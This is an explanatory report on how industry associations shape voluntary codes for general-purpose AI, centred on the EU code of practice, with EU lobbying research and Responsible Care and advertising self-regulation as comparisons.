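# How industry associations influence voluntary codes for general-purpose AI

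## What voluntary codes are and what industry associations do with them

A voluntary code is a written set of commitments that binds only the companies that choose to sign it. Developers of general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots, have signed several since 2023. Industry associations, organisations that companies fund to represent or coordinate them, have tried to influence what those codes contain.

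In May 2025, ten industry associations objected to the latest draft of a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was overseeing the last stage of work on the code. In a joint statement, EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025), the associations listed requirements they thought too burdensome, including a mandatory role for third parties in risk assessment, and asked for a "significantly simpler, less prescriptive" text. They warned that the code could otherwise "deter participation". CCIA Europe, one of the ten, had already described developers' adherence as "seriously at risk" in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024). Because developers did not have to sign the code, the Commission could not easily ignore these warnings.

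### From a company's promise to a code backed by law

The EU's 2024 AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model mainly as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products, according to *General-purpose AI models* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Under the Act, the most capable of these models carry "systemic risk", the possibility of large-scale harm, and their developers have extra duties.

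In self-regulation, an industry writes and polices its own rules. In co-regulation, a law sets the aims, or the fallback if the industry fails, and a code worked out with industry fills in the detail. The EU's institutions adopted similar official definitions in their *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003); a newer agreement dates from 2016. Both 2003 definitions name associations among the bodies that may do the work. In co-regulation, a legislative act "entrusts" the task to recognised parties, while self-regulating companies or associations adopt guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves", normally without the EU taking any position. Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), a policy brief on online platforms, puts more emphasis on negotiation, describing co-regulation as a process in which the regulator and the regulated companies work out the rules together,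 often with consumer groups and other outsiders.

Voluntary codes for AI vary in how strongly they bind companies. The weakest is a single company's promise, which the company can usually rewrite at will. An example is a safety framework, in which a developer states how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. A joint pledge is somewhat stronger because it has other signatories and breaking it brings some embarrassment. A recent example is the Dumfries House Principles of late 2026, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia accepted, among other companies. A nonprofit, the Ditchley Foundation, drafted the text rather than an industry association, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. A code is stronger still when an association ties it to membership, so that a company in breach can lose its place.

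The EU code for general-purpose AI is at the strong end of the range because it is backed by law, even though signing it is optional. The AI Act imposes duties on every developer that sells these models in the EU, and the code is one way for a company to show that it meets them. A developer that does not sign must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission, according to the Act's text as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The EU AI Act's *Article 56* also allows the Commission to write common rules itself if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, judged the code inadequate.

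The original Act went further and let the Commission give a code "general validity" across the EU, a term whose meaning was unsettled. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis from early 2025, favoured a reading under which this could have made the code binding even on companies that never signed it. A July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, replaced the paragraph granting this power with one that omits it.

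The same analysis distinguishes two meanings of "voluntary". Companies can choose whether to sign a code, and the code may also contain commitments that go beyond what the law requires. Much of the dispute over the EU code concerned those extra commitments. Associations argued that parts of the draft went beyond the Act, which would make signing the code harder than complying with the law another way.

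### Kinds of association, and three roles

Industry associations have little in common beyond who funds them. The most familiar type is the general trade lobby, which follows many laws at once and has AI developers as only some of its members. CCIA Europe represents large digital companies, most of them American, and Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* names Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google among them. BSA (2025), which co-signed the May statement, describes itself as the global trade association of the enterprise software industry. DigitalEurope brings together national technology associations and individual companies. The ten associations behind the May statement said their members ranged from model developers to firms that only use AI systems. A firm that builds on another company's model may well want that company to disclose more, so a joint position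 from such a group already contains a compromise.

The Frontier Model Forum is much narrower. Its *Membership* page lists six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A member must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. For this purpose, the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum is a technical body, and its *Our mission* page lists its tasks as identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing safety research, and helping companies, governments and researchers share information. These tasks do not include enforcing a code. Membership also does not determine how a company treats codes, since Meta is a member but refused to sign the EU code.

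A code-owning body holds the text of a code, revises it, and decides which companies may claim to follow it. Chemical industry associations do this with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that began in 1985. A self-regulatory organisation has more power because it can discipline its members, often under a public regulator. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers and investment firms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want a similar body for AI, which they plan to call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. FINRA works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange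 Commission, but the three companies intended to start without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

An industry association can lobby over a code that someone else writes, write one itself, or enforce one, and some do more than one of these. On the EU code, associations could only lobby. Independent experts prepared the text, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Article 56 of the AI Act lets the AI Office invite developers to help draft the code, while "industry" may only support the drafting.

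An association's role affects what it can change. An association that lobbies over a code can get the wording changed but has little formal say afterwards. One that writes the code decides what it covers and whether it includes any sanctions. One that enforces the code has to judge the companies whose fees pay its staff, and if it expels a company, it loses that company's fees and part of its claim to speak for the industry.

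There is still a good case for involving associations, since they often know better than a regulator what a measure costs and whether engineers can carry it out. But they share this knowledge while also promoting their members' interests. In April 2025 eight associations from Central and Eastern Europe argued, in a letter published with *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), that giving outsiders access to unreleased models would create security risks. This is a serious technical concern, but withholding access would also save developers money, and a regulator without its own engineers will struggle to judge how much weight the concern deserves.

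### Stringency, enforceability and uptake

Stringency is how much a code demands beyond what its signatories would do anyway. A long, detailed code can have almost no stringency if it only records existing practice. Signs of stringency include a measurable threshold at which a company must act, a duty to let outsiders test a model before release, and a fixed deadline. The EU code is fairly weak on measurable thresholds. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that it lets developers choose the measures they consider "appropriate" or in line with the state of the art, and requires them to justify the choice.

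A code is enforceable if someone can detect, prove and punish a breach. Signs of this are regular reports against stated indicators, independent audits, and a named sanction such as a fine or expulsion. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, very large platforms that sign a code undergo an independent audit of their commitments at least once a year. However, Interface found no standard method for these audits and warned that without better monitoring the arrangements could remain "performative". For general-purpose AI, the large fines, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, are for breaching the AI Act itself, though the Commission may take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

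Uptake covers which of the relevant companies sign, which parts they accept, whether they then comply, and whether they later withdraw. The share of leading developers that signed is a better measure of uptake than the number of signatures. Gardhouse and colleagues counted 24 signatories to the EU code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta's absence matters more than the presence of several small firms.

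These outcomes affect one another. A company can hardly be in clear breach of a code that asks only for "appropriate" measures, so vague wording weakens enforcement and lets companies sign without committing to much.

When signing is optional, a company signs if the code burdens it less than the alternative. Associations reason in the same way. The eight that wrote in April 2025 said that a code simpler than "customized alternatives" would encourage companies to adhere, and CCIA Europe complained in *AI Act* (2025) that the final text still left signatories worse off than non-signatories. A stricter text can drive companies away, but they will accept more when a credible threat of law makes staying out less attractive.

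The EU code offers some support for this picture, though the evidence is hard to interpret. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in spring 2025 that several large developers had said they would not sign the second draft. Google signed the final version, but said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it remained concerned about the code slowing AI in Europe. A company that dislikes a text and signs it anyway presumably thinks the alternative is worse. But the text had changed since the second draft, so Google's signature doesn't show whether the earlier threats were sincere.

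### Three companies and one association

The table illustrates the mechanism with an imaginary industry. All numbers are invented, and costs are in millions of euros a year. Ash already does much of what a code might ask, Birch does less, and Cedar does very little. A light code requires a published safety framework. A middle code adds tests against fixed thresholds, and a strict code also requires outside evaluators before every release. The last column shows what each company would spend to satisfy the regulator without signing a code.

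| Company | Light code | Middle code | Strict code | Staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Birch | 2 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| Cedar | 3 | 10 | 20 | 4 |

All three companies sign the light code. Cedar refuses the middle code because signing would cost it 10 and staying out would cost it 4. Only Ash signs the strict code. Suppose that each company reduces risk by 1 point if it follows the light code, 3 if it follows the middle code and 4 if it follows the strict code. The total reduction is then 3 points under the light code, 6 under the middle code and 4 under the strict code. The middle code reduces risk the most, even though one of the three companies rejects it, assuming that Cedar's models are no more dangerous than the others.

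If the three companies belong to an association that takes a position only when all its members agree, it can support only the light code, because Cedar will accept nothing else. When the association warns that members may refuse the middle code, this is true only of Cedar. A regulator who cannot see the table may assume it is true of all three, soften the text, and get 3 points instead of 6.

Unanimity can also be worth having. Suppose that a signatory loses 3 million in business to each rival that stays out. With Cedar outside, the middle code costs Birch 9 million, which is more than 8 million, so Birch leaves. Ash now has two rivals outside, so its cost rises to 9 million and it leaves too. The middle code ends up with no signatories, and the association was right to hold out for a text that everyone could accept. The value of unanimity therefore depends partly on how large the disadvantage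 to signatories is, and the association has an incentive to describe it as large.

Suppose, again ignoring lost business, that the government threatens a law that would add 14 million to each company's costs unless all three sign at least the middle code. If the companies see a one-in-two chance that the government will follow through, the threat adds 7 million to the expected cost of refusing. Refusing then costs Cedar 11 million and signing costs it 10 million, so Cedar signs and the association can back the middle code. If they put the chance at one in ten, the threat adds only 1.4 million and Cedar still refuses. The terms of the threat matter as much as its credibility. If the government would pass the law only if the whole code collapsed, Cedar could rely on the other two companies to prevent that, and refusing would cost it 4 million, as it did without the threat.

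Weak enforcement also lets members sign a code without fully complying. Cedar could sign the middle code, do only what the light one requires, and run a one-in-ten risk of a 5 million penalty. That costs it 3.5 million on average, less than staying out, so it signs even without any threat of law. Ash and Birch save money the same way. The association can then report that every member has signed the middle code, but risk falls by only 3 points, the same as under the light one.

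## Research on associations and companies lobbying in Brussels

Regulators who do not know what a rule would cost usually have to ask the companies that would pay for it. *Corporate Lobbying in the European Union* (Bouwen, 2002) bases a theory of EU lobbying on this dependence. Companies and associations supply information that the EU institutions need, and in return they get access, meaning a chance to put their case while the rules can still change. Other political scientists have tried to measure how often lobbying changes the result. The main studies concern laws rather than voluntary codes, which companies can refuse to sign.

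### What lobbyists offer in return for access

Bouwen distinguished three kinds of information and illustrated them with capital rules for banks. A large bank such as Barclays can explain how the rules would work in practice. The European Banking Federation can tell officials what banks across Europe want, and the Belgian Bankers Association can do the same for Belgium.

Each EU institution needs a different mix of information from lobbyists. The Commission drafts laws with a small staff, so it needs technical expertise most. The European Parliament receives a finished proposal and wants to know how it would affect the whole European sector. The Council, where national governments negotiate, mostly needs information about each country's own industry. Bouwen therefore expected large companies to have the best access to the Commission, European associations to the Parliament, and national associations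 to the Council.

In *A Comparative Study of Business Lobbying in the European Parliament* (2002), Bouwen tested these predictions on financial services. In interviews, he asked 22 Commission officials, 27 members of the Parliament or their assistants, and 14 national attachés to rank companies, associations and consultants by how regular and useful their contacts were. As predicted, European associations came first in the Parliament, though barely ahead of national ones, and national associations came first in the Council. But individual companies did not come first in the Commission, as he had predicted they would. Only six of the 22 officials ranked them first, while 15 chose European associations.

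Bouwen concluded that he had probably underestimated how much the Commission wants a view that represents a whole sector. His interviews covered one industry in 2000 and 2001, and access does not guarantee influence, since an official can listen and change nothing. Still, the idea of an exchange has support beyond his interviews. Eising (2005), in *The access of business interests to European Union institutions*, surveyed 800 EU and national business associations and explained their contacts with the institutions in a similar way.

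Associations have a wider view than single companies, but they are slower and offer less detail. A European federation often has national associations as members, and these have companies as members. Members have to negotiate a position at every layer, whereas a company's managers can settle its position among themselves. Association staff also cover more subjects and work further from the market, so they tend to know less about any one product. The final text is often general, because members can most easily agree by leaving out whatever divides them.

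A large company has good reason to lobby both alone and through associations. On its own, it can send engineers to explain a technical point within days and ask for exactly what it wants. An association can claim to speak for a sector, and it lets a company support an unpopular demand without putting its name to it. Joining several associations gives a company contacts in more institutions and capitals, and if it loses the argument in one association, it may find more support in another.

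*Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power, lists several bodies that defended targeted advertising in the debate over the Digital Services Act. Amazon, Google and Meta belonged to the trade association CCIA and to a Slovak innovation alliance, and took part in a small-business network whose organiser had set up a third group. An official who counted these three groups as independent would have overestimated how broad the support was.

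### Three ways of measuring influence

Influence is harder to observe than access, because it depends on what the rules would have contained without the lobbying. SOMO, for example, credits lobbying with the Parliament's decision to drop a full ban on surveillance advertising, which tracks people's online activity. Establishing this would require showing that the ban could otherwise have won a majority. One method for studying influence is process tracing, in which researchers collect drafts, letters, meeting records and interviews, and look for changes to a text that followed a group's intervention and have no better explanation. The method can detect a change to a single definition, but it misses conversations that left no record, and it takes so much work that most studies cover only a few cases. It also has difficulty separating the influence of groups that asked for the same thing.

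Researchers can also ask the people involved who was influential. Participants know about phone calls and informal conversations that no archive contains. However, lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate their success to the members who pay them and to play it down in public, and officials may not like to admit that a lobbyist changed their minds. Some answers will also reflect a group's general reputation more than what it did on the issue.

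Preference attainment compares what each group wanted with the final text. It can cover hundreds of groups, but it does not reveal how the text came about. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, used a version that takes account of the fallback, the outcome if nobody agrees on a new rule:

score = |ideal − fallback| − |ideal − outcome|

A positive score means that the outcome is closer to the group's ideal than the fallback would have been.

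In a hypothetical example, a law on outside testing of AI models is placed on a scale from 0 (no testing) to 100 (testing before every release). Without the law there would be no testing, so the fallback is 0. An association wants 30, a citizen group wants 90, and the law ends up at 40. Each group's score is its distance from the fallback minus its distance from the final law, so the association scores 30 − 10 = +20 and the citizen group scores 90 − 50 = +40. Both appear to have won, the citizen group by more.

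If the regulator had planned 40 before anyone lobbied, neither group would have changed anything, and both would have been lucky that the regulator preferred some testing to none. If the regulator had instead planned 70 and the association had talked it down to 40, the association would have won a 30-point concession, but the scores would be the same.

The scores also depend on groups being honest about what they want. Suppose the association publicly asks for 10 but actually wants 40. A researcher who relies on the public request records 10 − 30 = −20, a defeat. The true score is 40 − 0 = +40, because the association got what it wanted.

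Dür and colleagues accept that any single result may be luck, but argue that luck alone would not produce a consistent difference between types of group. This is only partly convincing, because a type of group that the regulator usually agrees with will be lucky repeatedly. They did find that business scored worse than citizen groups even when both stood equally far from the Commission's position, which partly answers this objection. But the comparison does not account for lobbying that had already shaped the Commission's position.

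### How often business wins

Two large research projects on EU laws suggest that business has less of an advantage in EU lobbying than many political scientists have expected. They expected business to dominate because it has money and expertise, and because governments depend on private companies for investment.

In *Lobbying in the European Union*, Klüver studied 2,696 interest groups on 56 policy issues. She combined a statistical analysis of groups' submissions to Commission consultations with an online survey, groups' websites and legislative records. She found that success depends less on the individual group than on its lobbying coalition, the groups that come together on one side of an issue. Coalitions did better when their members together supplied more information and had more citizen support and economic power. According to Dür and colleagues' summary of her results, whether a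 group represented business made no difference in itself.

This may explain why a technology company would want start-ups and small firms on its side. But Dür and colleagues found no reliable benefit from having more groups on the same side, and in some of their calculations a larger side did slightly worse. The two results are compatible if a few well-informed or popular allies help more than a large number of allies.

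Dür and colleagues went further than Klüver and concluded that business does worse than citizen groups. They examined 70 laws the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. In 95 interviews, Commission officials identified 112 disputed issues and placed the groups, the EU institutions, the fallback and the outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. This produced 1,043 positions, 651 of them from business. The researchers checked 251 of the positions against documents the groups had submitted, and the two matched closely.

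On noise limits for car tyres, for instance, manufacturers wanted no change, which was also the fallback, and environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all of them. The final limits of 70 to 74 decibels were three quarters of the way from no change to what the environmental groups wanted. By the formula above, the manufacturers scored −75 and the environmental groups +75.

The table gives the average scores that Dür and colleagues found.

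| Issues | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| All issues | −1.82 | +25.16 |
| High conflict between groups | −8.65 | +28.13 |
| Low conflict between groups | +9.57 | +15.76 |
| Parliament decides jointly with the Council | −2.64 | +30.78 |
| Mostly issues on which Parliament is only consulted | +23.59 | +14.05 |

Counting only gains and losses of more than five points, 65% of citizen groups gained and 12% lost, while 39% of business groups gained and 44% lost. Companies and associations both did worse than citizen groups. (Dür and colleagues give the overall business average as −1.82 in one place and −7.31 in another, but it is negative in both.)

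Their explanation starts with the Commission, which extends its role mainly by proposing new regulation. Citizen groups often want such regulation and business often opposes it, so business spends much of its effort trying to limit its losses. Business does better when few others are paying attention, or when it mainly has to persuade officials and governments rather than a parliament.

Which side appears more successful depends on the measure. On the median issue, the outcome lay in the middle of the scale and business was closer to it than citizen groups were, so business would appear more successful if success were measured only by distance from the outcome. Citizen groups score higher because their ideal outcome was so far from the fallback that almost any new rule was an improvement for them. In 36% of the business cases, the group's ideal was the fallback itself, so its best possible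 score was zero. The findings stayed the same when the researchers excluded every group in that position.

Critics can still argue that business wins earlier, by keeping proposals off the agenda or softening them before the Commission publishes them. The data cannot settle this because they begin with the published proposal. Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen list this first among the objections to their own finding in *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services* (2015). They answered that business often strongly opposed the published proposals, which would be odd if it had largely shaped them. That answer is reasonable for published proposals but does not cover those kept off the agenda. Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen's later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, added three case studies and reached the more modest conclusion that business is no more influential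 than other interests.

These data probably also miss influence over technical detail. The interviewers asked officials for up to three issues per law on which groups had disagreed, so a definition that only industry noticed and nobody contested would not appear. Nearly all of the laws had also been covered by at least two of five newspapers, which tilts the sample towards public disputes, where business does badly. On the 39 issues where no citizen group lobbied, business averaged +7.74. The study therefore probably understates how well business does across all EU rules, although it is strong evidence against the idea that business usually wins open disputes.

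### Technology companies and the AI Act

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on lobbying over EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO, which describes large technology companies as the biggest corporate lobbying force in the EU. The total covers all technology rules, so it does not show how much the companies spent on AI. Spending also does not measure influence, since a company may spend most when it expects to lose. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act and its companion law on competition, the Digital Markets Act, over the companies' opposition, though with concessions. For example, the final Digital Markets Act did not include structural separation, a possible penalty that Google had lobbied to remove.

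SOMO also describes how companies fund groups that appear to speak for others. During the debate on the Digital Markets Act, the Connected Commerce Council sent voting recommendations to members of the Parliament on behalf of a list of small businesses. When journalists contacted the businesses, most did not remember signing. Google had funded the council's EU work, and the council replied that it publicly disclosed the partnership. Bouwen's theory helps explain the tactic, because if officials give access to whoever can speak for many companies, appearing to do so can help a group gain access. Other groups that SOMO criticised, including one that receives most of its money from Apple, denied that their sponsors decided their positions.

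On AI, SOMO traces industry influence to an expert group the Commission set up in 2018. By its count, 37 of the 56 experts represented the technology industry. The Commission later chose to regulate AI much as it regulates product safety, using technical standards to detail the requirements, and industry often dominates the bodies that write such standards. SOMO sees this as evidence of corporate influence over the agenda. But the EU had regulated products through standards since the 1980s, so the Commission might well have chosen the same approach without the group, and there is no way to test this.

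The lobbying became more direct after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, when negotiators turned to general-purpose models. The heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft came to Europe to meet senior policymakers. France, Germany and Italy later opposed strict binding rules for these models and argued for self-regulation. SOMO attributes the shift to the companies' lobbying, although France and Germany also had domestic AI developers to protect. The final Act still imposed binding duties on model developers, but left much of the detail to a code.

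Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 responses to a 2020 Commission consultation, including 201 from companies and business associations. Respondents rated the importance of mandatory requirements, such as record-keeping, human oversight and clear liability rules, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.18 for business, 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for non-governmental organisations. Technology businesses averaged 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Companies and associations also gave similar answers.

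Business also rated the requirements as important, which does not quite fit the picture of an industry opposed to regulation. But groups can agree that human oversight matters and still disagree about what it should involve. In their written comments, business groups asked for fewer mandatory requirements and more self-regulation. CCIA Europe, for instance, warned that strict liability would have a "chilling effect on innovation". The consultation took place before general-purpose models became a central issue, and it recorded what groups asked for rather than what they obtained.

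### Applying these findings to voluntary codes

Bouwen's theory should apply fairly well to codes, because a code for AI models is highly technical and its drafters need to know what companies can do in practice. For the EU code, lobbyists had to reach both Commission officials and the independent experts who drafted the text, but the two groups could use the same kinds of information.

Companies have leverage over a voluntary code because they can refuse to sign it. An association can report that its members are unhappy, but it cannot sign for them, and a citizen group has nothing comparable to withhold. The developers of the most capable models should therefore have more bargaining power over a code than they have over a law, and more than their associations have over the code.

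The finding that business tends to lose is less likely to apply to voluntary codes. The European Parliament does not vote on a code, and business did much better on laws where the Parliament had little power. After Dür and colleagues accounted for other differences, business and citizen groups did about equally well on those laws. This suggests that business is not at a disadvantage when a parliament has little power, but not that it dominates. The comparison is also loose, because those laws bound every company they covered, unlike a voluntary code.

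The fallback is different too. When negotiations over a law fail, little usually changes, which suits many companies. If the EU code had failed, developers would still have had duties under the AI Act, and the Commission could have written common rules itself. In the earlier example, the association wanted outside testing at 30, got 40, and scored +20 with a fallback of 0. If the alternative to a code is a set of Commission rules at 80, the same text scores 50 − 10 = +40, although the code is no softer. A company that expects little enforcement outside the code might place its own fallback much lower, so members of one association can disagree about whether the same text is a gain.

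A code can also have a different outcome for each company, unlike a law, which has one outcome for everyone it covers. Suppose a citizen group wants outside testing at 90 and the drafters of a purely voluntary code set it at 90. With a fallback of 0, the group scores +90, even if every developer refuses to sign and the amount of testing stays at 0.

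## Codes run by associations in chemicals and advertising, 1985 to 2025

The chemical industry is the best-studied case of an association writing a code and then having to get its own members to follow it. Canadian producers started Responsible Care in 1985, the year after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), adopted the programme in 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the proportion of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls also showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless companies hurt careful ones too. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they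 had emerged only in industries that the public or government considered unsafe or untrustworthy.

### Responsible Care without sanctions

The CMA made the programme a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in the codes for areas such as pollution prevention, plant safety and transport. The codes specified procedures but not results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a chemical process or using less office paper.

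Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the CMA a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody from outside had to check it. The CMA's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme. When King and Lenox wrote, it had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It relied on offers of help and on embarrassment in front of other executives.

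King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care could work through gentle persuasion. American factories above a certain size must report their releases of toxic chemicals every year, and they combined the reports for 1987 to 1996 with data on the number of employees at each site. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit. A facility's score was its emissions minus this estimate, so a positive score meant that it was dirtier than similar facilities. A firm's score was the average for its facilities, weighted by size.

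When the programme began, members were dirtier than non-members of similar size in the same branch, and they were more likely to work in dirty branches. In the main comparison, members' scores then improved by 0.045 points a year less than those of otherwise similar firms, a modest difference of about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, firms still improved more slowly as members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak because it relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not help.

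King and Lenox also compared total emissions before and after the programme began. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by only about 2. They mention that the programme may have helped the environment mainly by directing public pressure at companies outside it.

One explanation for the poor results is that membership shielded companies from outside pressure. A company with a bad record is more likely to face lawsuits, campaigns and inspections, so it gains most from a membership that makes it look like other companies. After an accident, it can cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. Once it has joined and the pressure eases, it also has less reason to spend money on cleaner production. Economists call it adverse selection when the worst performers are the keenest to join, and moral hazard when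 members make less effort because nobody is checking.

The evidence for moral hazard is stronger than the evidence for adverse selection. Most of the companies that took part in 1990 already belonged to the CMA when it adopted the programme, so they cannot have joined to hide behind it. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than those that stayed out, which fits adverse selection, but King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies into the association.

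The slower improvement has other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start, or they may already have made the cheapest improvements. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members were still improving.

Later research dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To help separate the programme's effect from differences between companies that join and those that don't, it used outside factors that made a firm more likely to take part but did not directly affect its plants' pollution. It found that participation increased plants' pollution relative to comparable plants. *Testing the effects of self-regulation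 on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same economists, applied this method to accidents and found that participation reduced them.

The two results are compatible. An explosion is visible at once, costs the company a great deal and damages the whole industry's reputation, so members have good reason to share what they know about preventing one. Routine emissions attract little attention, and the company saves money by not reducing them. An unenforced code may work reasonably well when it helps companies do what already serves their interests, but badly when it asks them to spend money on changes nobody will notice.

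### Audits and the value of membership

Some political scientists have been more optimistic about voluntary programmes. They think of a programme as a club whose main benefit is a good reputation, which members can share without using it up and the club can deny to other companies. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, argue that this explains why a company would join a programme when it could take the same environmental measures alone. The reputation is valuable only if membership reveals something about a company, so clubs need entry standards and audits.

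An example with invented numbers shows why audits matter. Suppose that following a code costs a company 4 million euros a year, while pretending to follow it costs 1 million. If every member follows the code, the association's reputation is worth 10 million a year to each of them. A company that follows the code then gains 6 million, but one that pretends gains 9 million. As more members pretend, outsiders notice and the reputation loses value. If it loses value in proportion to the share of members pretending, it is worth less than 4 million once that share passes 60%, and a company that follows the code would do better to leave.

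Now suppose an auditor catches half the pretenders and the club expels them before they benefit. Pretending then brings an expected 5 million in reputation and still costs 1 million, for a gain of 4 million. Companies gain 6 million by following the code, so they follow it. In this example, the auditor only has to catch more than 30% of pretenders to make following the code more profitable. But even a thorough audit changes nothing if the club never expels anyone.

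A club also has to decide how many members to have. In van 't Veld and Kotchen's *Green Clubs* (2010), a shared reputation loses some of its value as more companies join, but the environment benefits when more companies meet the standard. An association that runs a club for its members' benefit may therefore prefer a different size from the one that is best for the public.

The main evidence for club theory comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Facilities must pass an outside audit to be certified. Potoski and Prakash examined about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. In a later book, Prakash and Potoski reported that certified facilities also polluted less on average. But an international standards organisation owns ISO 14001, so these results do not show that an industry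 association would run an audited programme equally well.

After King and Lenox's criticism, the CMA, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began to overhaul Responsible Care. Terry Yosie of the council told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that it had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system". From 2005 the council required members to be certified by outside auditors. This allowed a more direct test of whether the lack of checking had been the main problem. If it had been, members should then have started to improve faster than other companies.

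Third-party certification does not appear to have reduced emissions or accidents at association members' chemical plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined 1,136 facilities over the same years. It compared the change in accidents at members' facilities after 2005 with the change at other companies' facilities and found no significant difference. Since accidents are rare, a small improvement would be hard to detect.

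Part of the reason may be that the auditors examined a management system, and a company can have excellent procedures and still emit a lot, particularly under a code that never set a level of emissions. ISO 14001 has the same limitation, but a system of records and deadlines should be fairly good at preventing breaches of existing regulations, the outcome that Potoski and Prakash measured. It is harder to explain why certified facilities also polluted less. They may have differed from Responsible Care members from the start, since a facility chooses to seek ISO certification, while a chemical company must accept Responsible Care to belong to its main lobbying association.

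The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that third parties audit nearly 1,200 member facilities and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, these figures don't show whether Responsible Care caused the reduction, which could be due to regulation, new technology or changes in what the companies produce.

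The rigour of Responsible Care also varies by country. *Voluntary Codes*, a Canadian volume on private governance, describes the Canadian, American and Australian programmes as relatively strong, but notes that chemical associations in many countries did not make participation a condition of membership.

King and Lenox contrasted the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident. The institute inspects its members' plants, and twice it gave its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case carried out its own inspection and ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox cite, considered the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had two advantages that few associations share, a small membership and regulation that limited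 competition between members. King later argued more generally, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

### How advertising bodies handle complaints

Advertising associations have solved part of the enforcement problem by letting the public bring cases. Many European countries have a self-regulatory organisation for advertising. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) is among the best known and operates much like the others.

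A committee of advertisers, agencies and media companies writes the code, which requires advertisements to be honest and socially responsible, among other things. Advertisers fund the system through a levy, usually 0.1% of what they spend on advertising. A separate body collects the money so that the people who judge complaints do not know how much any company has paid. This reduces the risk that they will favor large contributors, but the system still depends on the industry's willingness to fund it.

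Anyone can complain to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) for free. ASA staff first decide whether the advertisement might break the code, and settle minor cases informally. In a formal investigation, the advertiser has to provide evidence for its claims. The ASA Council, most of whose members come from outside the advertising industry, then decides the case. The ASA publishes the ruling, including the advertiser's name, and tells the advertiser to change or withdraw an advertisement that breaks the code.

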